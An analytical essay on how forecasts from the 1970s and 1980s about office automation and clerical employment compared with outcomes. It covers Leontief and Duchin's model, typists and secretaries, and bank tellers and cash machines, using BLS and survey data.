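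- Scenario 3 had them adopt it faster.
- Scenario 4 kept the technology of scenario 3 but cut demand until there were enough workers to meet it.

The most alarming numbers come from comparing scenario 3 with scenario 1. By 2000, clerical employment is 45 percent lower and management employment 41 percent lower with fast automation than without it. But scenario 1 was impossible, because its employment nearly doubles between 1978 and 2000, which would take far more workers than the country was going to have. Even scenario 3 requires more workers than the projected labour force of 157 million. To bring employment within that limit, Leontief and Duchin cut demand by 4.4 percent for 1990 and 17.8 percent for 2000, which produced scenario 4.

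They estimated that more than 5 million clerical workers and 744,000 managers could be unemployed in 1990. They assumed that 124 million people would be available for work, with the same mix of skills as in 1978, when 17.8 percent of jobs were clerical. About 22 million people would then want clerical jobs, but the model projected only about 17 million, roughly as many as in 1978. The forecast therefore did not require clerical employment to fall. The other 5 million people would be unemployed because schools and employers would keep training workers for office jobs whose number had stopped growing, while a similar number of jobs stood vacant elsewhere.

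Leontief and Duchin also did not forecast mass unemployment overall. In 1984 they wrote that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on whether this would happen by 2000, and in their 1986 book they concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by then.

Leontief and Duchin allowed no source of productivity growth except computers, and this assumption distorted the rest of their forecast. Demand for food rises and farm work makes little use of computers, so the model needs proportionally more farm workers. In Hunt and Hunt's tabulation of the results, employment of farmers and farm workers grows by almost 46 percent between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. Leontief and Duchin did not expect this to happen; they made the assumption to isolate the effect of computers. But it probably lowered the clerical forecast too. Farms and other unautomated industries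 needed so many people that the model required more workers than were available, and the cut in demand that corrected the shortage also reduced office employment.

OTA found another fault, which works in the opposite direction. The model assumes that US workers produce everything Americans buy, including the new machines. But the country was importing a growing share of its capital goods, and the jobs making those goods were abroad.

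### The calculation for typists

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processing affected 100 percent of a typist's time and saved 80 percent of that time, and that 70 percent of typists would have a word processor by 1990. Multiplying the three figures, as for the form clerks, gives 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the same typing would take 56 percent less labour.

Leontief and Duchin made the same assumptions about saving and adoption for secretaries, but took 24 percent to be full-time typists and the rest to type for 20 percent of their time. Secretaries therefore spent an average of 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.2) = 39 percent of their time typing. Applying the saving and adoption assumptions cuts the need for secretaries by 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22 percent. Separate assumptions about networks linking office machines cut it further.

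The 80 percent figure, which means that one typist with a word processor does the work of five, is the weakest of these numbers. Hunt and Hunt traced it to an article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, which claimed that word processing raised output by 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin had also cited studies that found savings of up to 50 percent, one of them at a Wall Street law firm, and a report of a 20 percent saving in a research organisation. They didn't explain why they preferred the largest figure. The table shows the results of their calculation with the smaller figures, keeping everything else the same, and how much the volume of work would have to grow to keep the number of jobs unchanged.

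| Saving on typing time | Typists: cut in labour | Growth in work that offsets it | Secretaries: cut in labour | Growth in work that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (their assumption) | 56% | 127% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% (law firm) | 35% | 54% | 14% | 16% |
| 20% (research organisation) | 14% | 16% | 5% | 6% |

To keep every typist employed until 1990, the amount of typing would have had to grow by a little over one percent a year under the lowest figure, or more than double under the highest. The three sources that Leontief and Duchin cited therefore support forecasts ranging from a minor adjustment to the loss of half of all typists' jobs.

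The share of time matters almost as much. OTA lists the study's assumptions about secretaries for 2000 rather than 1990, and in its list word processing affects 80 percent of their time instead of 39. The same calculation then gives a cut of 45 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), about twice as large. There is no obvious reason why secretaries would type so much more in 2000 than in 1990, so either OTA or Hunt and Hunt may have misread the study. In any case, nobody had measured how secretaries in general spent their day well enough to rule out either share.

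Leontief and Duchin expected managers to use the time saved to ask for more drafts at first, but thought a well-run installation would stop this. In effect, they assumed that word processing would not lastingly increase the amount of work offices asked for. Evidence from law firms suggests otherwise. One of the 50 percent savings came from Mary Murphree's research on Wall Street, and OTA cites her later work as evidence that support staff at large law firms grew several times faster than the number of lawyers after word processing arrived. Jobs can evidently grow in the same kind of office that makes a large saving per page.

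### What the model forecast for 1995, and what happened

Hunt and Hunt obtained the detailed results from Duchin and tabulated those for scenario 4 over 1982–95 to compare them with BLS's projections for the same years.

| Group | 1982 (thousands) | 1995 (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34.0% |
| Professionals | 16,292 | 25,858 | +58.7% |
| Managers | 11,218 | 12,484 | +11.3% |
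| Clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1.4% |
| – secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7.2% |
| – office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72.4% |
| – bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18.2% |
| – telephone operators | 355 | 356 | +0.3% |
| – cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39.4% |
| – other clerical | 9,853 | 10,024 | +1.7% |

Leontief and Duchin simulated the 1982 figures rather than measuring them. Their simulation was already several years old by 1982 and did not include that year's recession. It has 107.3 million jobs, even though it leaves out public administration, while the household survey counted about 99.5 million people at work. Some of the gap comes from people with two jobs, but the simulation's starting point was probably too high, so comparing rates of growth is safer than comparing numbers of jobs.

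The forecast fall of 1.4 percent in clerical jobs is milder than the forecast for most office jobs because the clerical group includes cashiers. Without cashiers, the fall is 5.2 percent. The whole group would have gained 6.1 million jobs if it had kept its share of employment, but projected changes in technology and in the mix of industries removed 6.4 million.

The comparison has to start in 1983 and exclude cashiers, because the household survey changed its categories that year and moved cashiers in with sales workers. Clerical employment then rose from about 16.4 million in 1983 to 18.4 million in 1995, or 12 percent, while total employment rose by 24 percent. Leontief and Duchin wrongly forecast a decline, and their growth rate would have produced a 1995 figure about 15 percent too low. They were right, however, that clerical work would shrink as a share of total employment. BLS had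 expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as all jobs. OTA put BLS's forecast growth for office employment at around 25 percent. If that rate also applied to clerical workers, BLS's forecast was about 11 percent too high, and the outcome fell between the two forecasts, slightly closer to BLS's.

The forecast for managers was much less accurate. Leontief and Duchin expected their number to grow 11 percent, but the household survey recorded growth of about 60 percent, from 10.8 million in 1983 to 17.2 million in 1995. Inflated job titles may explain some of the error, but it is too large for them to explain all of it. BLS's 1981 projections had also missed this growth.

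Comparing forecast and actual shares of employment in 2000 avoids the problem of the model's inflated totals. The forecast shares below come from scenario 3. The actual shares, which have cashiers added back to the clerical group, are approximate because the household survey's categories had changed since 1978.

| Group | Share of jobs, 1978 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 15.6% | 19.8% | about 19% |
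| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | about 15% |
| Clerical, with cashiers | 17.8% | 11.4% | about 16% |

The model's forecast for professionals was fairly accurate. It correctly predicted a decline in clerical workers, but the predicted decline was about three times as large as the actual one. It got the direction wrong for managers. Leontief and Duchin thought that linked office systems would let organisations run with fewer managers. One plausible explanation for the error is that managers ask for more analysis when it becomes easier to produce, as BLS had noticed in 1982, and somebody has to read it and act on it.

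### Forecasts for banks, insurers and other office industries

J. David Roessner led a team of ten at Georgia Tech that forecast clerical jobs in banking and insurance to 2000 for the US Department of Labor. The team described each job by six functions, such as input, processing and communication, so that the description would not depend on current machines. They then estimated how much time clerks spent on each function and how much of it new technology would save by 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000. For these estimates they drew on two rounds of questions to eight experts from each industry. In the banking forecast, workload grew in a straight line from 1.1 million clerks' worth of work in 1980 to 2 million in 2000, while the time needed for each unit of work fell by 59 percent. That left 824,000 clerks, 25 percent fewer than in 1980. The forecast decline in insurance was 39 percent. OTA gives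 smaller declines, 10 and 22 percent, perhaps from a different run of the model. Most of the forecast decline came after 1990, because the team expected optical scanning and voice recognition to be in widespread use by 1992 and to eliminate the keying of data. They also expected artificial intelligence to produce "self-generating" software by 1998. These advances did not arrive on schedule. If demand grows in a straight line and labour savings accelerate, the number of jobs will always fall eventually, so the result depends almost entirely on the dates the team chose for those breakthroughs.

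Matthew Drennan's forecast (1983) was much simpler and much less alarming. He assumed that six office industries, including banking, insurance and business services, would each grow as they had between 1969 and 1979, and he extended the 1970–78 changes in their staffing ratios to 1990. The clerical share of jobs in these industries had fallen by nearly 3 percentage points from 1970 to 1978, and he forecast a similar fall by 1990. He projected that clerical jobs would grow by 34 percent from 1978 to 1990, compared with 45 percent for all jobs in the six industries. He called the expectation of slower clerical growth "firmly based", and it proved correct for the economy as a whole. In a second version, he assumed that productivity would grow half a percentage point faster each year, which cut clerical growth to 25 percent. This version has the same flaw as the larger models: it lets productivity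 rise without letting prices fall or sales increase. Drennan also expected the growth of managers' jobs to slow sharply, and was as wrong about that as Leontief and Duchin.

Porter (1987) was the only forecaster of the period to calculate the growth of office work separately. In *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, he used experts' estimates of both the labour that automation would save and the extra work that offices would take on as information became easier to handle. The model forecast a modest net decline in employment. This was still too pessimistic for clerical workers before 2000, but the modest result is some evidence that the size of the forecast losses depended on leaving out growth in demand for office work.

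### The critique of 1986, and its own forecast

The most thorough contemporary review of these studies was by Hunt and Hunt, who praised Leontief and Duchin, Drennan, and Roessner for stating their assumptions openly but rejected most of those assumptions. Their main objection was that the studies combined an extraordinary change in technology with ordinary growth in demand. Leontief and Duchin took their demand figures from BLS, while Roessner and Drennan extrapolated theirs. If office machines cut costs as much as Leontief and Duchin or Roessner supposed, banks and insurers would lower their prices or offer new services and customers would buy more, so the assumptions about technology and demand were inconsistent.

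They also objected to calculating job losses across the economy directly from the time a machine saves on a task. A firm whose only secretary saves a fifth of her time still employs her, and she spends that time on other work. Banks and insurers had bought much of the equipment before the forecasts began and could not make the same gains from it again. New systems break down, need maintenance and staff training, and rarely fit an organisation at first. The economist Bela Gold, who had studied technological change for more than 25 years, had concluded that even major innovations had "fallen far short of their expected effects". A firm that invests in office computers may also spend less on other improvements, so its productivity may grow no faster than usual.

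Hunt and Hunt criticized Roessner's forecast partly on empirical grounds. He forecast that in 2000 every kind of clerical job would need between 39 and 47 percent of the time it needed in 1980, so receptionists, filing clerks and computer operators would all decline at nearly the same rate. But between 1970 and 1978, the staffing ratio of messengers in banking fell by 60 percent while that of computer operators more than doubled. Hunt and Hunt suspected that Roessner's six functions were too general to capture the differences between jobs.

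Critics of Roessner's dates also argued that even ten years stretched the ability to forecast occupations, because beyond that point forecasters can imagine a technology with no rivals, no breakdowns and no customers who dislike it. This is persuasive in Roessner's case, but it does not show that long-range forecasts are always too pessimistic about jobs, and a forecaster who refuses to look beyond ten years will miss a decline that takes twenty.

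Hunt and Hunt based their own forecast on a breakdown of the growth in clerical jobs from 1972 to 1982, in their report to the National Commission for Employment Policy. Of about 4 million new jobs, some 3 million came from the growth of the economy, 600,000 from the growth of industries that employ many clerks, and at most 450,000 from rising clerical staffing ratios. In finance, by contrast, the clerical staffing ratio had begun to fall, but growth outweighed the effect by more than six to one.

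They concluded that there was "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline to come. They considered an absolute fall "extremely unlikely" for the foreseeable future, expected average or slightly below-average growth, and found it very hard to believe that growth could be much below average over the next decade.

Hunt and Hunt correctly forecast that clerical employment would grow, contrary to the forecasts of mass losses. It grew by 12 percent between 1983 and 1995 and by 14 percent between 1983 and 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological change and employment* (1987) listed clerical workers among the fastest-growing groups of the preceding years. But Hunt and Hunt were wrong about how much clerical employment would grow. Total employment grew by 24 percent and 34 percent over the same two periods, so clerical growth was about half the average in the first and less than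 half in the second. Staffing ratios fell, as BLS and all three academic studies had predicted, and Hunt and Hunt had given too much weight to a decade in which the ratios were still rising. They were also certain that the number of secretaries would increase, but it fell.

OTA's judgment in 1985 was less confident and, for clerical workers, closer to the truth. It thought the most likely outcome for office jobs was slowing growth and "even eventually an absolute reduction". Clerical jobs did decline, but more than twenty years later. In BLS's employer survey, office and administrative support jobs stayed near 23 million until the recession of 2007–09, which eliminated more than 1.5 million of them. Most never came back, and in 2018 there were only about 21.8 million, although the economy had some 10 million more jobs than in 2007. In 2019 statisticians moved stock clerks out of the group,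 which cut it by about two million and makes later figures hard to compare. OTA's wider category of all office jobs has not declined, because the number of managers and professionals working in offices kept increasing.

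## Typists and secretaries: a decline forecast too early, then too small

Typists and secretaries did the office work that computers most obviously threatened. Typists produced documents all day, often in a pool that served a whole department. Secretaries typed too, but most worked for one person or a few, and they also took dictation, answered the telephone, filed papers and arranged meetings.

Forecasts that typists and secretaries would decline began with the word processor, which let a typist correct a page without retyping it. In 1976 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) published a report on the office of the future. Its author predicted that managers in 1985 would have no personal secretaries, as Gil Press recounts in *The Future is Not What it Used to Be*. They would share a pool of assistants and dictate their memos to a "word processing specialist". *The Omni Future Almanac* (1982)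 listed typists and secretaries among the jobs that technology would make obsolete by the 21st century, according to Gizmodo's *17 Jobs That Robots Were Supposed to Have Stolen By Now*.

In Britain, the Equal Opportunities Commission paid for a study of office technology and women's jobs that began in January 1979 (*Reports and Working Papers*, 1981). In July 1982 a member of parliament cited the commission's estimate that 170,000 office jobs would be lost by 1990, and the minister replied that such estimates had "wide margins of error" (Hansard, 1982).

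Other forecasts of the time predicted growth in clerical jobs. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* cites both a Siemens estimate that 40 percent of office work would be suitable for automation and a US Labor Department forecast of 4.8 million new clerical jobs by 1990. The wording suggests that Siemens was estimating how much work could be automated, not how many jobs would be lost, as Harman reported, so both figures could have been right.

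### Employment since 1970

No survey covers both occupations for the whole period, so the table combines three sets of figures. Hunt and Hunt compiled the figures from the census and the household survey. The figures from 1988 on come from the data behind BLS's projections, which rely mainly on employers. The last column shows each forecast in the first row after its target date.

| Year | Typists (thousands) | Secretaries (thousands) | Source | Forecasts that had fallen due |
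|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,042 | 2,876 | Census | |
| 1972 | 1,025 | 2,964 | Households | |
| 1980 | 1,043 | 3,944 | Households | |
| 1982 | 942 | 3,847 | Households | |
| 1988 | 985 | 3,373 | BLS projections data | SRI, for 1985: managers have no personal secretary |
| 2000 | 482 | 3,368 | BLS projections data | Leontief and Duchin, for 1990: typing takes 56% less labour. *Omni*, for 2000: both jobs obsolete. BLS, for 2000: 924 typists and 3,944 secretaries |
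| 2024–25 | 40 | 3,453 | BLS projections data | |

The apparent drop of almost half a million secretaries between 1982 and 1988 comes from the change of data source. Using the household survey, Hunt and Hunt found that the number of secretaries started growing again after the 1981–82 recession, though more slowly than in the 1970s.

The figures for typists can mislead in a similar way. In the census, the number of typists fell by 23 percent between 1970 and 1980, to 800,000, while in the household survey it did not change. For 1980, the census counted 243,000 fewer typists than the household survey, but 114,000 more secretaries and 111,000 more keypunch operators, who typed data into machines. Those two surpluses together nearly equal the shortfall, so the census probably put many of the same people under different titles. The household survey has its own break in 1982, the year of the word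 processor reclassification, when its count of typists fell by 89,000 and its count of keypunch operators rose by 116,000.

Adding the two occupations together avoids most of this trouble. There were about 1.3 million typists and keypunch operators in both 1972 and 1982. In 1988 there were 1.4 million typists and data entry keyers, BLS's new name for keypunch operators. The total fell to 950,000 in 2000 and about 170,000 in 2025. So the number of people whose main job was keying did not begin to fall until at least twelve years after SRI's forecast.

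Sources differ on whether the number of secretaries fell after 2000. The household survey found about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004 and 2.1 million in 2024, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* gives a 2024 figure of 3.45 million, slightly more than in 2000.

Medical secretaries probably account for much of this gap. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, drawn from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data, gives 502,800 executive secretaries for 2024, and there were 156,300 legal secretaries. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives 1.89 million ordinary secretaries for 2025. Subtracting all three from the total leaves roughly 900,000 medical secretaries, four times as many as in 2000. Many of them may give a different job title in household surveys. Without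 legal and medical secretaries, BLS's figures show a fall from 2.8 million in 2000 to about 2.4 million. Even this comparison is rough, because the government reorganised its job categories in between.

### Why the jobs lasted through the 1980s

Word processors spread slowly at first. INPUT (1981), a market research firm, estimated that just over 300,000 were installed in the United States and expected four times as many by 1985. About 4.9 million people worked as typists and secretaries, so there was one machine for every 16 of them, and the expected growth would have brought that to one for every four. A survey that Hunt and Hunt cite found that nearly a quarter of secretaries may have had direct access to a word processor by late 1982. SRI's date of 1985 was therefore far too early. Given these figures, Leontief and Duchin's assumption that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990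 looks reasonable, so slow adoption by typists can't be the main reason their forecast failed.

Offices had little experience of buying machines to save labour. Allen (1981), in *The job impact of information technology in the office*, reported an estimate that British employers had about £5,000 of fixed assets per shop-floor worker and £500 per office worker. Allen saw this gap as an opportunity, since word processors were getting cheaper and staff more expensive, but it also meant that most offices had little equipment to start with.

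Organisations that did buy the equipment often struggled to use it well. Butler Cox Foundation's *Office Systems* (1984), written for large organisations, argued that the real gains depended on reorganising office work. The Butler Cox Foundation (1985) then conceded that the office revolution had "proved much easier to write about than to achieve". Managers had found it hard to build systems clearly relevant to their users, and lacked good criteria for choosing investments.

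Many offices were also too small to justify automation. INPUT thought a full-featured word processor would pay for itself in any office that needed two or more typists, which left out offices with a single secretary. *Science for the People* reported that only about 1.5 million of the country's 3.5 million offices were considered large enough for some form of automation.

Whether saved time could eliminate a job also depended on how many people shared the work. If word processors save a fifth of each typist's day, a pool of ten can do the same work with eight, but ten offices with one secretary each still need ten secretaries. This probably helps explain why typists' jobs disappeared before secretaries' jobs.

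Because each document took less time, people also asked for more typing. INPUT said that word processors raised productivity most where documents went through many drafts, which is also where it is easiest to ask for another. Suppose a report takes an hour to type and a word processor cuts each later draft from an hour to 15 minutes. Three drafts then take 90 minutes instead of three hours. If the author now asks for nine drafts, they take three hours and the saving is gone. Nobody measured how many extra drafts people asked for across the economy, but Hunt and Hunt observed that computers had so far created "a veritable mountain of paper reports".

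Office work was growing anyway. The number of secretaries rose by about 120,000 a year between 1972 and 1980, so new technology could save a good deal of labour before the occupation began to shrink.

### The projection for 2000

By 1988 the alarming forecasts had been wrong for years. BLS assumed that office automation would slow growth in the combined number of secretaries, typists and stenographers, but not reverse it. The table uses Alpert and Auyer's figures for the outcome.

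| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change, 1988–2000 | Actual change | Absolute percent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processor operators | 985,000 | −6.2% | −51.1% | 91.7% |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 2,903,000 | +13.2% | −2.0% | 15.6% |
| Legal secretaries | 263,000 | +25.5% | +12.7% | 11.3% |
| Medical secretaries | 207,000 | +58.0% | +10.0% | 43.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 452,000 | −5.6% | +4.2% | 9.4% |

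BLS expected typists' jobs to decline, but they fell about eight times as much as projected. Typists lost 503,000 jobs, more than any other occupation that Alpert and Auyer scored. BLS expected secretaries outside law and medicine to gain 385,000 jobs, the seventh-largest projected gain of any occupation, but they lost about 59,000. A forecast of no change would have missed these secretaries' employment by only 2 percent, although it would have been slightly less accurate than BLS's forecast for typists.

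BLS's staffing ratios were even further off than these errors suggest, an extreme case of its usual caution. In effect, BLS expected typists' share of all jobs to fall by about 19 percent, and it fell by 60 percent. BLS also underestimated how much the industries that employed typists would grow, which partly offset this error. With the true industry totals, its staffing ratios would have given about 1.1 million typists in 2000, more than there had been in 1988.

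### The typing moved to other people

Alpert and Auyer give several reasons for the decline. Office technology made secretaries more productive, so one secretary increasingly worked for several managers. Managers also did more of their own word processing and filing. E-mail and voice mail cut the work of typists and stenographers. Competition and corporate restructuring reduced office staff too. The employment figures show how the ratio of managers to secretaries changed, but not how much each cause contributed.

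BLS projected the number of managers in 2000 almost exactly, at 15.01 million against an actual 15.00 million, so its overestimate of secretaries came from expecting too many per manager. There were 3.6 managers for every secretary of any kind in 1988 and 4.5 in 2000. At the 1988 ratio, there would have been about 4.1 million secretaries in 2000, roughly 750,000 more than there were. The ratio is only a rough measure, because secretaries also work for professionals.

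Hunt and Hunt had found an early sign of this. The number of clerical workers per manager rose through the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and slipped slightly after 1979. They thought this was consistent with a significant change in clerical employment, though the decline was small and came during a recession.

The forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s did not allow for managers doing their own typing. Leontief and Duchin's calculation for typists, for example, included only word processors used by the typists themselves. Suppose a manager takes 5 minutes to dictate a letter and 2 to check it, and a typist takes 15 to type it. If the manager instead writes an e-mail in 12 minutes, the total time falls from 22 minutes to 12, though the manager's own time rises from 7 minutes to 12. The typist's time falls to zero, whether or not she has a word processor. The loss of typing work therefore depended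 on how many managers adopted computers, but the forecasts were based on the number of typists.

SRI's author wrote that computing power then costing almost $25,000 would cost less than $1,000 by 1985 and fit into a briefcase, but he still expected managers to dictate rather than type. Press argues that managers thought typing was beneath them until the personal computer gave it some prestige. Press offers no measurements, but the idea explains how a forecaster could be right about the computer's price and wrong about who would use it.

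Managers needed connected computers as well as cheap ones, because an e-mail can replace a memo only if the recipient is on the same network. Hunt and Hunt found that in the mid-1980s much office hardware and software was incompatible, and that the newer communications systems lagged well behind the spread of small computers. US microcomputer sales rose from 385,000 in 1981 to 2.1 million in 1984, but nobody knew how many went to businesses. Sales then slumped, and one explanation was that firms were still working out how to link the machines they already had. This delay probably explains much of why typists' jobs lasted through the 1980s and then disappeared quickly.

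Stenographers had already lost work to other people in much the same way, after executives adopted dictation machines. There were 2.3 secretaries for every stenographer in 1950 and 44 in 1980.

Some of the secretaries' other work may have gone to people with different job titles. BLS overestimated secretaries, typists and stenographers by just over a million jobs, and underestimated general office clerks, receptionists and office supervisors by a combined 788,000. Total employment also grew more than BLS had projected, so these errors don't prove that one group took over the other's work. But a firm that replaced two secretaries with a receptionist and a general clerk would have contributed to both errors while saving little labour.

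### Legal secretaries, medical secretaries and data entry keyers

Secretaries in law and medicine were more secure, at least until 2000. The number of legal secretaries grew by 12.7 percent and the number of lawyers by 16 percent, so the ratio between them barely changed. BLS's projection for legal secretaries was too high mostly because it overestimated growth in the industries that employ them. With the true industry totals, its error would have been 4.6 percent, so BLS judged the effect of the technology fairly well. But by 2024 there were 156,300 legal secretaries, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, 47 percent fewer than in 2000.

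For medical secretaries, BLS got the staffing ratios wrong. It expected their number to grow twice as fast as the number of physicians, but it grew by 10 percent, almost the same rate as physicians. Alpert and Auyer attribute the shortfall to office technology and to medical assistants, who took over some of the secretaries' tasks as those tasks became quicker. Medical practices and hospitals added 114,000 medical assistants over the period and only 20,000 medical secretaries, which fits this account. The number of medical secretaries has since far passed the 327,000 that BLS projected for 2000, if the estimate of 900,000 is anywhere near right, but the projection was still wrong for a student choosing a career in 1990.

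Data entry keyers did better than BLS expected. The projection was off by only 9.4 percent because two larger errors partly cancelled. The error would have been 17.1 percent with the true industry totals and 18.9 percent with the true staffing ratios. Keyers' jobs had seemed as easy to automate as typists' jobs, and Roessner's experts had expected optical scanning to eliminate much of the keying in the 1990s. The jobs probably lasted because nobody else in the office was ready to take over the task. Managers could type their own letters while composing them, but somebody still had to copy the figures from customers' paper forms, and customers could not enter the figures themselves until they were online. Employment of data entry keyers fell from 471,000 in 2000 to 131,800 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*.

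### How late the decline came

SRI published its forecast in 1976. Typists still held almost a million jobs in 1988 but had lost half of them by 2000, so the steep fall began at least 12 years after the forecast and the number of jobs halved within 24 years of it. The large fall came roughly ten years later than SRI's target years of 1985 and 1990. The lag was longer for secretaries. They held as many jobs in 2000 as in 1988, and the 40 percent fall in the household survey came after 2004, which was 28 years after the forecast.

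By 2000 there were 54 percent fewer typists than in 1980, close to the 56 percent cut that Leontief and Duchin had calculated for 1990. The match is largely a coincidence. Their figure was the cut in labour for a fixed amount of typing. They also expected typists with word processors to do the same work in less time, but much of the work went to people who weren't typists.

BLS projected only a small decline after 12 years in which the predicted losses had not appeared. Those years were some evidence that the earlier forecasts had been wrong, but weak evidence about the next 12, because few managers yet had networked computers. In 1988, a forecaster would have learned more by tracking the spread of those computers than the number of typists, which gave little warning.

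These two occupations can't provide a general rule for how long such declines take to begin. Typists and secretaries used the same machines, often in the same building, yet their declines began at least a decade apart. Both occupations also shrank, whereas many others that forecasters once thought doomed never did and so have no lag to measure. An average based only on the occupations that shrank would wrongly imply that every other threatened occupation will eventually shrink too.

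The timing of the decline is hard to predict even with few typists left. NewsNation's *The 10 jobs expected to decline over the next decade* reported that BLS projected a fall of 38 percent, or 15,200 jobs, between 2023 and 2033, which implies about 40,000 typists in 2023. There were 40,400 in 2025, and BLS now projects a fall of 34.4 percent by 2035. In an occupation this small, survey error could hide a loss of a few thousand jobs, so it is too soon to tell whether the earlier projection was wrong.

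## Bank tellers, cashiers and bookkeepers: how demand and job content changed the outcome

Typists lost most of their work to managers who had their own computers. Machines also took some work from bank tellers, cashiers and bookkeepers, as forecasters had expected. But the number of tellers kept rising for about forty years after the first cash machine, and the number of cashiers grew twice as fast as employment overall. Of the three occupations, only bookkeeping shrank before 2000.

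### How much more service has to be sold

Suppose a bank has 100 tellers who handle a million transactions a year, and a machine halves the labour that each transaction takes. The number of tellers it needs then depends on how many transactions customers make. It needs 50 if they still make a million a year and 100 if they make two million.

| Transactions per year after the machine | Tellers needed |
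|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 1,500,000 | 75 |
| 2,000,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 150 |

Employment falls unless the volume doubles, and rises only if it more than doubles.

How much sales grow depends partly on price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each one percent cut in price. Suppose a machine halves the labour a bank needs per transaction, so transactions must double to keep the same number of jobs. If wages are the bank's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price halves, and an elasticity of 1 is enough. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, and the elasticity must be about 2.4, because (4/3)^2.4 is about 2. The same machine can therefore threaten jobs more where labour is a small part of the cost, because the price falls less.

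Sales also grow with population and incomes. If they grow 3 percent a year, they double in about 23 years. If the machine takes that long to spread, employment ends up where it started, even if the price doesn't affect how much customers buy. If it spreads in five years, sales will have grown by only 16 percent, and about 42 of the 100 tellers will lose their jobs.

Cash machines complicate this example because they can handle the extra transactions. In The Street's *Why banks love their iPhone apps* (2016), a partner at the consultancy Bain estimated that a transaction cost a bank $2 to $3 with a teller, ten cents at a cash machine and a few cents on a phone. Cheaper withdrawals encourage people to withdraw money more often, but banks don't hire tellers to handle the extra withdrawals. Tellers could gain from cash machines only if the machines led banks to offer more of something that still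 needed tellers.

### Tellers and cash machines

The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. By 1973 the New York Times was reporting that the machines could replace up to 75 percent of tellers. The banking software company MX quotes this forecast in *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will* (2020).

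BLS projected that the number of tellers would rise from 225,000 in 1970 to 337,000 in 1980, but the actual number was 506,000. Carey and Kasunic attributed the error mainly to the banking industry growing much faster than BLS had expected. They also remarked on the "seeming anomaly" that an approaching cashless society had so many more jobs for tellers and cashiers than BLS had projected. BLS had not expected machines to reduce the number of tellers by 1980. At 1970 staffing ratios, its industry forecasts would have given only 270,000 tellers, so it must have expected tellers to become a larger share of bank staff.

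The projection for 2000 was much closer. BLS projected that the number of tellers would grow 4.6 percent from 522,000 in 1988, and it grew 6.2 percent, to 555,000. Leontief and Duchin had forecast a fall of 18 percent between 1982 and 1995. But the BLS projection was close because two large errors cancelled. Alpert and Auyer found that it would have missed by 18.3 percent with the true industry totals and by 15.2 percent with the true staffing ratios.

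The direction of the two errors can be inferred from the figures for new-accounts clerks, who also work in banks. BLS overestimated employment of these clerks by 16.2 percent, but would have missed by only 2.4 percent with the true industry totals. So it had expected banks to employ more people than they did. Since its teller projection still came out right, BLS must also have underestimated tellers' share of bank staff. Tellers had gained from the growth of banking in the 1970s, whereas in the 1990s banks kept more of them relative to other employees than BLS expected.

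Boston University economist James Bessen explained why banks still wanted tellers. According to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, he found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 20 to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened them in places where they would previously have been unprofitable, and the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting money and more time selling the bank's services.

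Bessen's figures explain why ATMs did not cut teller employment by a third, but not why it rose. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent, so urban branches would have had 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93 times as many tellers as before, a fall of 7 percent. Keeping the number of tellers level would have taken 54 percent more branches. Banks outside the cities may have made up the difference, or the averages may be too rough for a calculation this precise. ATMs also saved much less labour than the 1973 forecast implied, 35 percent per branch rather than 75 percent.

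*Creative Destruction From ATMs* (econlife, 2015) overstates the evidence when it says that the cash machine increased the number of tellers. It cites figures from 1985 to 2002, when the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, or about 5 percent. Between 1988 and 2000, tellers' share of all jobs fell by about 13 percent. That decline is too slow to threaten the occupation, but the machines do seem to have slowed its growth.

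The change in what tellers did is harder to measure. Some of the selling went to other occupations. The number of loan officers and counsellors rose by 31 percent between 1988 and 2000, five times as fast as the number of tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* still describes mostly routine transactions, and adds that tellers may also recommend products and refer interested customers to other staff. Tellers learn the work through brief on-the-job training, and their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, about 16 percent below the median for all workers. Selling probably gave banks a reason to keep tellers, but it did not turn the job into a different one.

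### Did deregulation open the branches?

Deregulation gave banks another reason to open branches in those years. In *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015), Timothy Taylor accepts Bessen's account but adds that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, both within states and across state lines. The Richmond Fed also describes a long era of branch expansion that deregulation made possible, as large banks bought smaller ones and extended their reach.

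Both explanations could be true, since a bank needs permission to open a branch and must expect it to be profitable. National totals are not enough to separate the two explanations, because cash machines spread while the rules were loosening. Comparing states that changed their rules at different dates would be a better test. If branches multiplied in each state soon after its rules changed, regardless of how many cash machines its banks had, deregulation was the main cause.

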